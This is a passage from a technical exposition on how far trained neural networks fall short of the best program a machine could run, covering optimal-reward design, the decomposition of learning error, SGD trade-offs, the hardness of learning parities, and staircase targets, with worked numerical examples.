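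Suppose a machine can run only two programs, and each question has two possible answers. The cautious program gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 every time. The confident program gives it 0.99 on nine questions out of ten and 0.4 on the tenth. If the loss is −ln(probability of the correct answer), the average losses are

cautious: −ln 0.6 = 0.51

confident: 0.9 × (−ln 0.99) + 0.1 × (−ln 0.4) = 0.10.

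A method that minimises the loss picks the confident program, which gets 90% of the questions right. The cautious program gets all of them right, because it always gives the correct answer the higher probability. If accuracy is the score, perfect training therefore falls short by 0.1. A third program that gave the correct answer a probability of 0.99 every time would be best on both loss and accuracy, but this machine can't run it.

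In reinforcement learning the same gap can open between two rewards. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, a dissertation supervised by Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis, separates the reward that evaluates an agent from the reward that guides it. The designer's task is then to choose

r* = argmax V(agent guided by r), over the available rewards r,

where V still uses the designer's own reward. An agent that could maximise any reward perfectly would have nothing to gain from a separate one, since the designer's reward would already lead it to the best behaviour. A limited agent may do better with a different reward. For example, a chess program may learn more easily if it gets a reward for capturing the queen, even though the designer only cares about winning.

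The one-weight Q-learner from the previous section shows how this works. Acting earned 2 in situation A and −1 in situation B, the network's estimates were w and 3w, and training settled at w = −0.1, where the agent always passed and earned nothing. Now let the designer train it with a reward of −0.5 in B. The average adjustment is proportional to

(2 − w) + 3 × (−0.5 − 3w) = 0.5 − 10w,

which is zero at w = 0.05. Both estimates are positive, so the agent always acts and earns 0.5 per episode by the designer's original measure. That is the best this machine can do. The less accurate reward has removed the whole shortfall.

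The right substitute reward depends on the agent. A training reward of +0.5 in B would also make the one-weight agent act every time, but a network with a separate weight for each situation would learn to act in B too, and would earn 0.5 instead of its best possible 1. Sorg makes the same point about *potential-based shaping*, a popular way of adding helpful rewards that generally ignores the agent's limits. Even the best such rewards are suboptimal for some agents and environments. Sorg instead learns the reward by gradient ascent while the agent operates, and in several simulated environments this produced better agents than using the designer's reward directly.

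All of this assumes, as Sorg does, that the designer knows what to score. If the score for a self-driving car doesn't penalize driving on the hard shoulder, the bounded-optimal program may well drive there, and its shortfall will be zero. A better search for programs won't fix this, because the fault is in the score.

### Any network is optimal for some machine

If we can choose the machine and the score freely, we can make any network look optimal. We could define a machine that runs only this network, or a score that gives 1 for behaving exactly as the network does and 0 otherwise. A subtler way is to build answers into the machine. Murfet and Troiani describe an interpreter that recognises part of a particular program and looks up the result in a table instead of computing it. A program that is very slow on an ordinary interpreter could be the fastest one on this machine.

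The objection is correct about what the definition allows. But the tricks work only if someone picks the machine, the environment or the score after seeing the network. If we fix all three beforehand, for reasons unrelated to the network, whether a better program exists is a factual question. Several choices may still be reasonable, so anyone who reports a shortfall should say which machine, environment and score they used.

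Suppose our 7-billion-weight network answers each rail-map question immediately and gets 70% right. The best values below are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. The last row gives the training procedure's average score over many tasks, which we also suppose is 0.70.

| Machine | What can vary | Best value | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The network's layout, with one pass per answer | Weights | 0.72 | 0.02 |
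| A chip, with the time the network takes now | Layout and weights, but no ordinary software | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A chip, with time for 1,000 written tokens and a search tool | Weights, written reasoning, and use of memory and tools | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| The training cluster, with a fixed budget and network layout | Training procedure | 0.71 | 0.01 |

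## Learning theory: dividing a network's error into parts

Learning theory has a standard way of dividing a trained network's error into three parts. One part would remain even with the best weights for the network's layout. Another arises because the network learned from too few examples, and the third because training stopped before making full use of them. Which parts count towards the network's shortfall from the best program depends on what we treat as the machine.

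### Approximation, estimation and optimisation error

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, compare four predictors:

- f*, the best predictor of any kind;
- f_F, the best predictor in a chosen family F, such as all the functions that one network layout can compute;
- f_n, the predictor in F with the lowest loss on the n training examples;
- f_t, the predictor that training actually returns.

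Let L be a predictor's expected loss, meaning its average over the whole training distribution and not just over the sample. The excess loss of the trained network is then

L(f_t) − L(f*) = [L(f_F) − L(f*)] + [L(f_n) − L(f_F)] + [L(f_t) − L(f_n)].

The first bracket is the *approximation error*, which comes from the limits of the layout. The second is the *estimation error*, which comes from learning on a finite sample. The third is the *optimisation error*, which comes from stopping before the best fit to that sample. Bottou and Bousquet average each term over the random choice of training examples.

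Here is an example with invented numbers. Even the best predictor has some loss, because a sentence can continue in more than one way.

| Predictor | Expected loss | Error added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best of any kind | 1.70 | |
| Best weights for the layout | 1.90 | 0.20 (approximation) |
| Best fit to the training examples | 2.00 | 0.10 (estimation) |
| Trained network | 2.05 | 0.05 (optimisation) |

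The excess loss is 0.35. To calculate the shortfall, we define a program's value as minus its expected loss. If the layout is the machine, the bounded-optimal program is the one with the best weights, and the shortfall is 2.05 − 1.90 = 0.15. This includes only estimation and optimisation error, because the best weights have the same approximation error.

If the chip is the machine, the shortfall also depends on the choice of layout. Suppose another layout with the same running time can reach 1.85, and no other program on the chip does better. The shortfall is now 0.20, and the additional 0.05 was previously counted as approximation error. The other 0.15 of approximation error still isn't part of the shortfall, because no program on this chip can avoid it.

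The excess loss is at least as large as the shortfall on any of these machines, so an upper bound on the excess loss is also an upper bound on the shortfall. But the excess loss may be large just because the machine is too weak for the task.

### When data runs out first, and when compute does

Bottou and Bousquet ask how a designer should choose the family of predictors, the number of examples and the accuracy of the optimisation, given limits on examples and training time. Their question is close to the bounded-optimality problem for a training cluster. A larger family lowers the approximation error but usually raises the estimation error and takes longer to train. More examples lower the estimation error but also take time. Stopping earlier saves time but adds optimisation error.

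If the examples run out first, training can continue until the optimisation error is negligible, and only the other two errors matter. Bottou and Bousquet call this *small-scale* learning. In *large-scale* learning, time runs out first. The names don't refer to the size of the network, so training a huge model can be a small-scale problem if it has already used all the available text.

In the large-scale case, a cruder optimiser can produce a better network. The loss on the sample is only an estimate of the expected loss, so minimising it very precisely helps little. If the estimation error is 0.10, cutting the optimisation error from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the total error by only 0.009. Spending the same time on new examples may lower it more.

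They mainly compare two versions of gradient descent. The full version, GD, computes the slope from all n examples before every step. *Stochastic gradient descent*, SGD, uses one randomly chosen example per step (in practice, usually a small batch). They analyse a simple case, where the prediction is linear in the weights and the loss surface is a single bowl.

| | GD | SGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time for one step | n × d | d |
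| Steps to get within ρ of the lowest loss on the sample | κ × ln(1/ρ) | ν × κ² / ρ |
| Total time | n × d × κ × ln(1/ρ) | d × ν × κ² / ρ |

Here d is the number of weights, κ is the ratio between the bowl's greatest and smallest curvature, and ν reflects how noisy the slope from a single example is. The table leaves out constant factors and smaller terms. The total for SGD doesn't depend on the number of examples.

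Suppose we have a million examples, 10 weights, κ = 10 and ν = 10. Under a favourable statistical assumption, the estimation error is about 0.0001. To reduce the optimisation error to the same level, GD needs 92 steps of a million slopes each, or 92 million in total, while SGD needs 10 million. To reduce it to 0.000001, GD needs 138 million and SGD needs a billion, so GD is the better optimiser when we want great precision. But the extra precision barely reduces the total error here, because the estimation error is a hundred times larger than 0.000001.

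The difference can be greater when the estimation error falls slowly with more data. In the slowest case Bottou and Bousquet consider, cutting the combined estimation and optimisation error to a tenth takes SGD about ten times as long and GD more than a hundred times as long.

*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion for a fixed time budget, but warns that SGD's advantage shrinks when the loss surface is a long, narrow bowl. SGD is also sensitive to its step sizes. In one example with a single weight, the designer overestimates the curvature, so the steps shrink too quickly. After a billion steps, the weight is still more than 0.01 away from its best value.

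These rates aren't proven for real networks, because the loss surface of a real network isn't a single bowl. The argument about how to spend limited time applies more generally, because the sample loss of any predictor is only an estimate of its expected loss.

Either compute or data can limit a language model. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) treats compute as the constraint when text is plentiful. When text is scarce, extra compute only allows more passes over the same tokens. The paper cites a finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that, for their models and data, up to four passes worked almost as well as training on new text, after which the benefit of more compute quickly diminished. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, expect data to become the limit soon.

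### Networks that can fit every example

Bottou and Bousquet assume that exactly one predictor fits the examples best. This assumption usually fails for a network large enough to fit every example exactly. According to *Compressive Sensing* (2026), such networks usually have infinitely many exact fits, many of which predict new data wrongly.

Suppose a network predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its input is (1, 2) or (1, 0), with equal probability, and the correct answer is always 5. The best weights are (5, 0), which get both inputs right. But the training sample contains only one example, with input (1, 2), so any weights that satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it exactly. If gradient descent starts at (0, 0), it always changes w₂ by twice as much as w₁, because the error's slope is twice as steep in w₂, so it ends at (1, 2). These weights give the answer 1 instead of 5 for the input (1, 0). Their expected squared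 error is (0 + 16)/2 = 8.

The split between estimation error and optimisation error depends on which best fit to the sample we choose. If we choose (5, 0), the estimation error is 0 and the optimisation error is 8. If we choose (1, 2), the estimation error is 8 and the optimisation error is 0. Both have zero training loss, so we can't use the sample to choose between them. The shortfall is 8 either way, because it depends only on the sum of the two errors.

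*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms differently. Its optimisation error is the difference in *training* loss between the trained network and the best fit. This error is zero in our example. Its statistical error is the largest gap between expected and training loss for any weights the network could have. This avoids the arbitrary choice, but it can make the bound useless. Weights of −995 and 500 also fit our one example perfectly, and their expected squared error is 500,000. Some of the theories the paper reviews therefore limit the size of the weights instead of counting them.

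An optimiser's tendency to prefer some fits over others is its *implicit bias*. In our example, gradient descent found the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. In classification, when a flat boundary can separate the training examples into two classes, many such boundaries do so equally well. As *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) reports, Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, under suitable step sizes, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the one with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest examples. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (2026) lists later work on margins in some nonlinear networks and on the biases of other optimisers.

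An implicit bias can reduce the shortfall without reducing the training loss, but only if it suits the task. If the correct answer for the input (1, 0) had been 1, the weights (1, 2) would have been the best possible. The bias acts as a guess about the examples missing from the sample.

When a network fits its training examples exactly and also works well on new ones, gradient descent may not be the only reason. Another method, *guess and check*, draws random sets of weights until one fits the training examples. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) compares the two methods in a simplified theoretical setting. Random fits get worse on new examples as the network becomes wider, where gradient descent provably does better, but they improve as the network becomes deeper. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) tests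 1,000 random near-fits for networks whose layers are all linear. The results agree with a theorem that gives a sufficient number of examples for such fits to generalise. Most fits can therefore be good if there are enough examples, at least in these very simple networks.

In the older theory, test error first falls as a network grows, because the approximation error falls, and then rises, because the estimation error grows faster. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that this trade-off would suggest, though not prove, that learning should be impossible for some architectures that people use. In practice, test error can fall again once the network is large enough to fit every training example, a pattern called *double descent*. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports that researchers have seen this second fall in several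 kinds of model, including deep networks, and also during a single training run.

Double descent shows that a larger family doesn't have to raise the error, but not that the shortfall gets smaller. A larger layout is a different machine with its own best weights. Suppose we replace the network in the first table with a larger one that trains to a loss of 1.95 instead of 2.05. If the best weights for the larger layout reach a loss of 1.75, its shortfall is 0.20 instead of 0.15, even though it's the better network.

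### Training that never reaches the best fit

If training uses each example only once, each step on average follows the slope of the *expected* loss, rather than the loss on a fixed sample. One can still define the best fit to the examples seen so far, but training isn't approaching it. Each further step also adds data, so estimation and optimisation error change together, and there's no clean way to separate their effects.

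Some recent theories leave out the best fit. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), for example, combines all error other than the unavoidable and approximation errors into a single excess term. If the network's layout is treated as the machine, this term is the gap between the trained network and the best program for that machine.

*Scaling Laws for Dynamic Mini-Batch SGD in Sketched Linear Regression* (2026) divides the same quantity again. If training were repeated many times with different random examples, one part of the error would come from the distance between the average final weights and the best weights, and the other from the variation of individual runs around that average. For example, suppose the best weight is 3 and the excess loss is (w − 3)². If half of the runs end at 2.6 and half at 3.0, the average excess loss is (0.16 + 0)/2 = 0.08.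 The average weight is 2.8, so its distance from 3 accounts for (2.8 − 3)² = 0.04, and the variation between runs accounts for the other 0.04.

This division is more useful in practice because the two parts have different remedies. Longer training can bring the average closer to the best weights. Smaller steps reduce the variation but also slow progress toward those weights, so they help most near the end of training. The exact split depends on a squared loss and a linear model. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) extends the analysis to repeated passes over the data, again for linear regression.

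*Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) gives an upper bound on a transformer's error, with separate optimisation and statistical terms. The optimisation term dominates in a "compute-starved" stage and the statistical term in a "data-limited" stage. Because these terms are parts of an upper bound, their sizes needn't match those of the actual errors.

Repeated passes over the same data can also cause overfitting. Yang and colleagues trained language models repeatedly on fixed sets of 10 to 100 million tokens. At a fixed model size, the loss on new text was lowest after about 9 to 14 passes and then rose, while the training loss kept falling. Larger models reached their lowest loss on new text in fewer passes.

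In such a case, the optimisation error can be negative. Suppose that in our first example training stops early, at an expected loss of 1.97, while the best fit to the sample has an expected loss of 2.00. By Bottou and Bousquet's definition, the optimisation error is −0.03. The estimation error is 0.10, so the shortfall is 0.07, smaller than the 0.10 that would have resulted from finishing the optimisation.

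Yang and colleagues explain part of the late rise with a simplified model in which only the last layer of weights learns. They separate the error that independently trained networks share from the error that differs between them. Averaging the outputs of k networks divides the differing error by k and leaves the shared error unchanged. If one network has an error of 0.15, of which 0.09 is shared, averaging four networks gives an error of 0.09 + 0.06/4 = 0.105.

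In their language-model experiments, an average of four models beat a single model of twice the width by 0.16 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss under the natural logarithm). The comparison held the number of weights times the number of training tokens equal. Doubling a network's width roughly quadruples its weights, so both options should also take about the same number of operations to run. On a chip with enough memory and time for either, the wider model therefore falls short of the best program by at least 0.16 nats per token. If the machine is instead taken to be the wide network's layout, the comparison doesn't set a minimum shortfall, because that layout may not be able to run the four-model average.

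*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) also found large gains from averaging when data was fixed. Most of the improvement didn't depend on running the whole group, because a model an eighth of the group's size, trained to imitate it, kept 83% of the benefit.

Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) directly compared training on repeated and fresh examples in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*. They trained image classifiers for 100 passes over 50,000 images, then trained the same layouts for the same number of steps on 5 million images, using each image once. To get enough images, they made synthetic ones with a generative model and labeled them with another network. They measured error as the average probability that a classifier gave to wrong labels. For 500 randomly chosen layouts, the two versions' final errors were often within 3% of each other.

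In these experiments, using a hundred times as many distinct images made little difference over the same number of steps. The shortfall could still have been large, because the network with fresh images was trained by the same method and may also have been far from the best weights. Nakkiran and colleagues also stopped each comparison once the repeated-data network had nearly fitted its examples, and they expected the fresh-image network to keep improving after that.

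### Which parts anyone can measure

Suppose an engineer measures a loss of 2.05 on text that the network hasn't seen. This is a good estimate of L(f_t) if the text comes from the training distribution, but the other three numbers in the first table are still unknown. The shortfall is 0.01 if the best weights reach a loss of 2.04, and 0.45 if they reach 1.60, and the measurement is consistent with both.

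The training loss isn't enough to determine the size of each part of the error. The gap between training and test loss compares one network on two sets of data, so it differs from the estimation error, which compares two networks on the same distribution. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that when a network fits every training example, this gap is the entire test error. When the training loss isn't zero, finding the best fit can also be computationally hard. Scaling laws fitted to many training runs can estimate some of the unknown quantities by extrapolation, but the estimates depend on the formula chosen.

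Repeating the training several times shows how much the results vary, but not the error that all the runs share. *Position* (2025) similarly objects that current methods of estimating a model's uncertainty leave out approximation error and the bias of the estimates.

The theorems covered by Jiao and colleagues bound the terms instead of measuring them. Many assume that the optimisation error is zero. Newer ones compare the trained network with a good network that the theorist constructs by hand, so they don't need the best fit to the sample. But the full guarantees Jiao and colleagues present are for a special design, made of many independent subnetworks side by side, and for a form of gradient descent that keeps the weights within set limits. They don't cover an ordinary transformer with ordinary training.

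Comparing two layouts sometimes gives a lower bound on how far a trained network falls short of the best weights for its layout. Nakkiran and colleagues trained a convolutional network, which reuses the same weights across different parts of an image, and a fully connected network that can compute every function the convolutional one can. Both fitted nearly all of their 50,000 training images, but the convolutional network did much better on new ones. The best weights for the fully connected layout must do at least as well as the trained convolutional network. The fully connected network's whole disadvantage is therefore estimation and optimisation error, and its shortfall is at least the difference between the two test errors.

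## Learning theory: what gradient descent can and cannot find

More training can remove optimisation error when the loss surface is a single bowl, but a real network may have good weights that no practical amount of training will find. Theorists have proved that this happens for some tasks, and have found others where gradient descent reaches good weights quickly. Much depends on whether a task has simpler parts that training can learn first.

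### The worst case

Finding the best weights can be hard even for a network with three nodes. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest studied a network with n binary inputs, two hidden nodes and one output node. Each node computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs one of two values, depending on whether the sum passes a threshold. They asked whether any weights fit every example in a given training set.

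They proved that this question is NP-complete. Checking whether proposed weights fit is easy, but a fast method that always answered the question would also solve many other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. If the training examples make up the whole task environment, a method that always found the bounded-optimal weights would also answer the question, so finding those weights is at least as hard.

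The proof turns a puzzle into a training problem. The puzzle is to divide a set of items into two parts so that neither part contains the whole of any listed group. In Blum and Rivest's example, the items are 1, 2 and 3 and the groups are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The network gets one input per item. Its output must be negative for (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and positive for (0, 0, 0) and for the two groups, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1).

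Putting items 1 and 3 in one part and item 2 in the other solves the puzzle. The corresponding hidden nodes check whether

−x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ > −1/2 and 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ > −1/2.

The positive examples pass both checks, and each negative example fails one. If one part contained items 1 and 2, the node that rejected (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) would also have to reject the positive example (1, 1, 0). Six extra examples rule out other ways of combining the two nodes. The network can therefore fit the examples if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

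This is a worst-case result. Unless all NP problems are easy, any training method will fail or take too long on some sets of examples as n grows, but these may look nothing like photographs or text. A different network may also be easy to train on the same examples. Blum and Rivest describe a related three-node network that is also NP-complete to train, but a single node can fit the same examples if it receives the product of every pair of inputs along with the inputs themselves. With 50 inputs there are 1,225 such products, and linear programming, a standard method, finds the weights quickly.

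A larger network can't always help. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) points out that networks of moderate size can compute anything an efficient program can. Suppose the labels come from a cipher with a secret key, and look like coin flips to anyone without the key. A network with the key built into its weights predicts every label. If secure ciphers exist, no efficient method can learn to do this from examples, so the accuracy of any efficient training method will be about 0.5 lower than that network's. This limit applies to all efficient learning methods, so it isn't evidence of a weakness specific to gradient descent.

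### A small network that is hard to find

The parity task does reveal one. The input has n random bits, of which k are relevant. The label is 1 if an odd number of the relevant bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. The learner gets inputs and labels and has to work out which bits are relevant.

A small network can compute the label. Let s be the number of relevant bits that are 1. For k = 3,

label = R(s) − 2R(s − 1) + 2R(s − 2),

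where R(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. As s goes from 0 to 3, the formula gives 0, 1, 0, 1. Each R is one hidden unit (a *ReLU*) with a weight of 1 on every relevant bit and 0 on all the others. Continuing the pattern takes k units for k relevant bits. The best weights therefore get every label right, and a network that does no better than guessing has a shortfall of 0.5.

With 50 bits there are 19,600 possible sets of 3 relevant bits, and 10,272,278,170 possible sets of 10. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so after 44 examples the expected number of wrong sets left is below 0.001, even for sets of 10. That is enough data to identify the right set, but searching for it is hard because a nearly correct set gives no better predictions than a completely wrong one. If the relevant bits are 1, 2 and 3, the parity of bits 1, 2 and 4 matches the label only when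 bits 3 and 4 are equal, which is half the time.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, worked out what this means for the gradient. Write the label h as +1 or −1, let p be the network's output, and let g be the rate at which p changes as one weight increases. With the loss ½(p − h)², the slope for that weight is

average of (p × g) − average of (h × g).

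Only the second term, the correlation between g and the correct parity, depends on which bits are relevant. Parities of different sets are uncorrelated, so they act like perpendicular axes, and the squares of g's correlations with them add up to at most the average of g². With N candidate sets, the average squared correlation is at most 1/N of that. The part of the slope that identifies the relevant bits is therefore typically no more than 1/√N of the size of g. For 50 bits, this fraction is 1/140 for k = 3 and about 1/101,000 for k = 10.

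The bound holds for every network layout, so adding layers doesn't remove the problem. It applies at any weights chosen without knowledge of the relevant bits, such as the initial weights. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise in the slope, but halving the noise takes four times as many.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested a harder version, in which any subset of the bits could be relevant. Their network had one hidden layer, ten times as wide as the input, and could represent every parity. Its accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as the number of bits grew. At around 30 bits, where there are about a billion subsets, it made no visible progress in a reasonable time. They attribute the failure to uninformative gradients rather than to poor local minima.

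### A limit on learning from averages

A *statistical-query* algorithm can choose a quantity and receive its average over the whole distribution, accurate to within a small tolerance, but it has no access to single examples. Gradient descent with large batches is close to this, since each gradient is an average over many examples. Kearns introduced the statistical-query model and showed that parities are hard to learn in this model.

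The perpendicular-axes argument explains why. If the tolerance is 0.1 and the quantities lie between −1 and 1, a single query can correlate by more than 0.1 with at most 100 of the candidate parities, because 100 × 0.1² = 1. For all the others, the same uninformative answer is within tolerance, so each query rules out at most 100 candidates. Finding the right 3 bits out of 50 can therefore take about 196 queries, and finding the right 10 can take about 100 million. For k bits out of n, the number of queries grows like n^k when k and the tolerance are fixed.

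Other algorithms don't have this limit. If the labels contain no errors, each example is a linear equation in modular arithmetic, and a computer can solve 50 or 100 such equations almost instantly. This method fails if even a small fraction of the labels are wrong, and researchers believe every algorithm then needs n^Ω(k) steps, where the exponent grows at least in proportion to k.

### Training that looks stuck

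Gradient descent can solve small parity tasks. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained fifteen network configurations on inputs of n = 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which k = 2, 3 or 4 were relevant. They used three losses, three kinds of random starting weights, and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. Every combination had at least one step size, of the four tried, at which the network solved the task within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 attempts. The number of steps grew roughly like n^O(k), meaning the exponent was at most proportional to k. This is close to the statistical-query limit, but the exponent increased on larger tasks.

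The accuracy usually stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose suddenly. Barak and colleagues ran one set-up a million times and found no runs that succeeded early, as some would have if training had wandered at random until it happened on the answer. The time to success also depended much more on the starting weights than on the order of the examples.

Their theory offers a different explanation, which a small example can illustrate. There are five inputs of +1 or −1, two of them relevant, and the label is the product of those two, also called their parity. We start with a single ReLU that has a weight of 1 on every input, and use a loss that rewards agreement between its output and the label. The average slope of the loss is −0.1875 for each relevant weight and +0.0625 for each irrelevant one, so a gradient descent step increases the two relevant weights and reduces the other three.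 The first gradient therefore identifies the relevant inputs, even though a single ReLU can't compute their parity.

This difference shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2) as n grows, so detecting it takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. Barak and colleagues proved that two-layer ReLU networks with special starting weights learn the parity when each batch has about n^k examples. For small batches, their proof covers only an idealised architecture that multiplies several sums together. In a continuous version of that training, the error stays at 49% or more for nearly all the time before success, even though the relevant weights keep growing.

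Stopping on the plateau therefore leaves a shortfall of nearly 0.5. Training the same network further could reduce it to zero, but this can take far too long. With 1,000 bits and k = 10, ten hidden units are enough to solve the task, yet there are about 2.6 × 10²³ candidate sets, and checking a million per second would take more than 8 billion years.

### A network built to run another learning algorithm

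*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves a seemingly opposite result. If any efficient algorithm can learn a task from a reasonable number of examples, then some polynomial-size network trained by stochastic gradient descent can learn it to almost the same accuracy. Such tasks include parities with many relevant bits.

The proof builds a computer out of network parts. Some parts carry out computations and are designed so that training doesn't disturb them. Other weights serve as memory, and the network's structure ensures that each gradient step writes the right values into them. For parity, the network can run an equation-solving method on the examples as they arrive. A correct prediction produces no weight change, so the network would otherwise skip some examples. Abbe and Sandon deal with this by adding random bits.

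Ordinary training starts with random weights and a regular layout, whereas the designer of Abbe and Sandon's network has already put a learning algorithm into the starting weights, and gradient descent only runs it. If the machine is a whole training cluster, the theorem shows that restricting the cluster to gradient descent rules out no efficiently learnable task. It gives no reason to think that gradient descent will find the best weights for a standard transformer with random starting weights.

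The result also depends on updating the weights after single examples or small batches. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues found that what gradient descent can learn depends on the batch size and on how finely the computer rounds the slopes. If slopes lie between −1 and 1 and are rounded to the nearest 1/1,024, a specially built network can imitate any learning algorithm with batches of fewer than 128 examples, because each example's contribution survives the rounding. When the batch size is much larger than about a million times the logarithm of n, gradient descent can do no more than a statistical-query algorithm, whatever the network's design.

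### Very wide networks

For more regular networks, one well-known group of positive results relies on layers with a huge number of units. Tiny changes to all of these units can together change the output enough to fit the training examples. The weights therefore stay close to their starting values, and over that short distance the output changes almost linearly with the weights. Under a squared loss, the loss surface is then shaped nearly like a single bowl, and gradient descent can reach the bottom.

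This removes the optimisation error on the sample but can leave a large estimation error. A network that changes almost linearly during training builds no new features, so it works like a linear predictor with fixed ones. To learn the product of three unknown inputs out of n, any linear method needs on the order of n³ examples. As Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) point out in *The merged-staircase property*, it needs just as many when the target also contains simpler terms that could serve as clues. Networks that build new features can use those clues.

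### Staircases and leaps

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz compare two targets, with inputs of +1 or −1:

z₁z₂z₃ and z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃.

The first is a parity. The second contains the same parity along with two simpler terms, and gradient descent can learn it one input at a time. The label correlates directly with z₁, so the weights on z₁ grow first. Once the network has a feature for z₁, it needs only one more input to learn z₁z₂, and then one more to learn z₁z₂z₃. A target has the *merged-staircase property* if its terms can be put in an order where each adds at most one new input. For two-layer networks in a particular wide-network limit where features change during training, this property is necessary for learning from a number of examples proportional to n. It is also sufficient, apart from rare exceptions with finely balanced coefficients.

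The same three authors extended the idea to larger gaps in *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023). The *leap* of a target is the largest number of new inputs that any term adds, when the terms are in the best possible order. They conjecture that learning a target with leap L takes about n^(L−1) steps, or about n steps if L is 1. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, this gives the following figures for 100 inputs:

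| Target | Leap | Steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1 | 100 |
| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2 | 100 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 1,000,000 |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅ | 4 | 1,000,000 |

They proved a version of the conjecture for some targets with normally distributed inputs, using two-layer networks and a modified training method that handles the layers separately. They also trained an ordinary two-layer network of 300 units on a target whose four terms contained 1, 5, 9 and 14 of the 100 inputs. The network learned the terms in that order, with a plateau before each large leap.

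The last target in the table shows how such a plateau could mislead an engineer. A network that always outputs 0 has an average squared error of 2. After roughly 100 training steps, the network has learned z₁ and the error is near 1. The error then stays flat, and the network may take on the order of a million steps to learn the second term. Training looks finished during this plateau, but stopping there leaves a shortfall of about 1 in squared error.

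### Teaching the intermediate steps

A designer can also supply intermediate results. For a parity of ten bits, the training examples could include the parity of the first two relevant bits, then the parity of that result and the third bit, and so on for nine steps. Each step combines just two values. The first pair comes from 50 bits, and each step adds its result to the values available for the next. Checking every possible pair at every step takes 12,909 checks, compared with about 10 billion for checking every possible set of ten bits.

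Wies and colleagues (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that intermediate labels also help gradient descent learn parities. When the parity depends on half of the input bits, a simple sequence model trained with these labels can reach any desired accuracy in a number of updates that grows polynomially with the input length. Without them, its accuracy stays close to chance for most such parities unless the number of updates grows exponentially.

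*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) extended this work to a one-layer transformer that writes out intermediate results. If the loss includes the intermediate parities, and training supplies the correct earlier steps at each step, the model can learn the task in one gradient update. If the model has to continue from its own earlier steps, it can still learn efficiently with extra data for checking them. But if nothing in the loss depends on whether the intermediate steps are correct, any gradient method with limited precision still needs many updates, even though the model can write those steps.

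Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found a similar difference with images. Each example consisted of k small pictures, each of a line, and the label depended on whether an odd or even number of the lines sloped downwards. Training on this label alone worked for one or two pictures but failed for three, even after 20,000 steps. When training also used the slope of each line as a label, 2,500 steps were enough.

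But someone has to know the intermediate answers. Those answers also contain information about the solution, so a model trained on them gets more data than one trained only on final answers. Rewarding the final answer alone doesn't replace them. Suppose a model learns parity by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. A chain of reasoning that uses nine of the ten relevant bits and one wrong bit earns 0.5 on average, exactly as much as guessing. The average reward gradient again depends on the target only through a correlation with the correct parity, so the bound from perpendicular axes still applies. A model that starts with some knowledge of which bits are relevant could do much better, because the bound assumes that all the candidates are equally likely.

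### Parities in natural data

The shortfall can therefore be as large as 0.5 in accuracy, even for a network with more than enough capacity, when the target has no simpler parts that training can learn first. Natural data might contain few targets like this. The hardness results for parity assume that the inputs are independent and evenly balanced. If each input is instead +1 nine times out of ten, and the label is the product of three inputs, those three each have a covariance of 0.23 with the label and the others have zero. A learner can then pick out the relevant inputs one by one. Text and images contain many uneven frequencies and partial clues, which may be one reason gradient descent works so well on them.

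No one has proved how often natural tasks contain a step that has to be learned all at once. Barak and colleagues leave open how much language and programming tasks involve searches like the one in parity. We can't settle this from training curves either, because a network that has made no progress on a parity has the same loss as the best possible network would have if the labels were coin flips.

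## Controlled experiments in which the best answer is known

For some simple tasks, researchers can calculate the best possible answer, train a network, and compare the two.

The best answer is usually calculated without counting the computation needed to reach it, so the gap between it and the network's answer, like excess loss, is only an upper bound on the shortfall. A network that matches the calculated answer has no shortfall, but one that misses it may still have the best weights for its layout.

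### Predicting a coin with an unknown bias

Take a coin whose probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. Before each toss, a predictor has to give a probability of heads. The *Bayes-optimal* predictor is the one with the lowest expected loss. It considers every possible bias, weights each one by how well it explains the tosses so far, and averages their predictions. For this coin, the result is a short formula:

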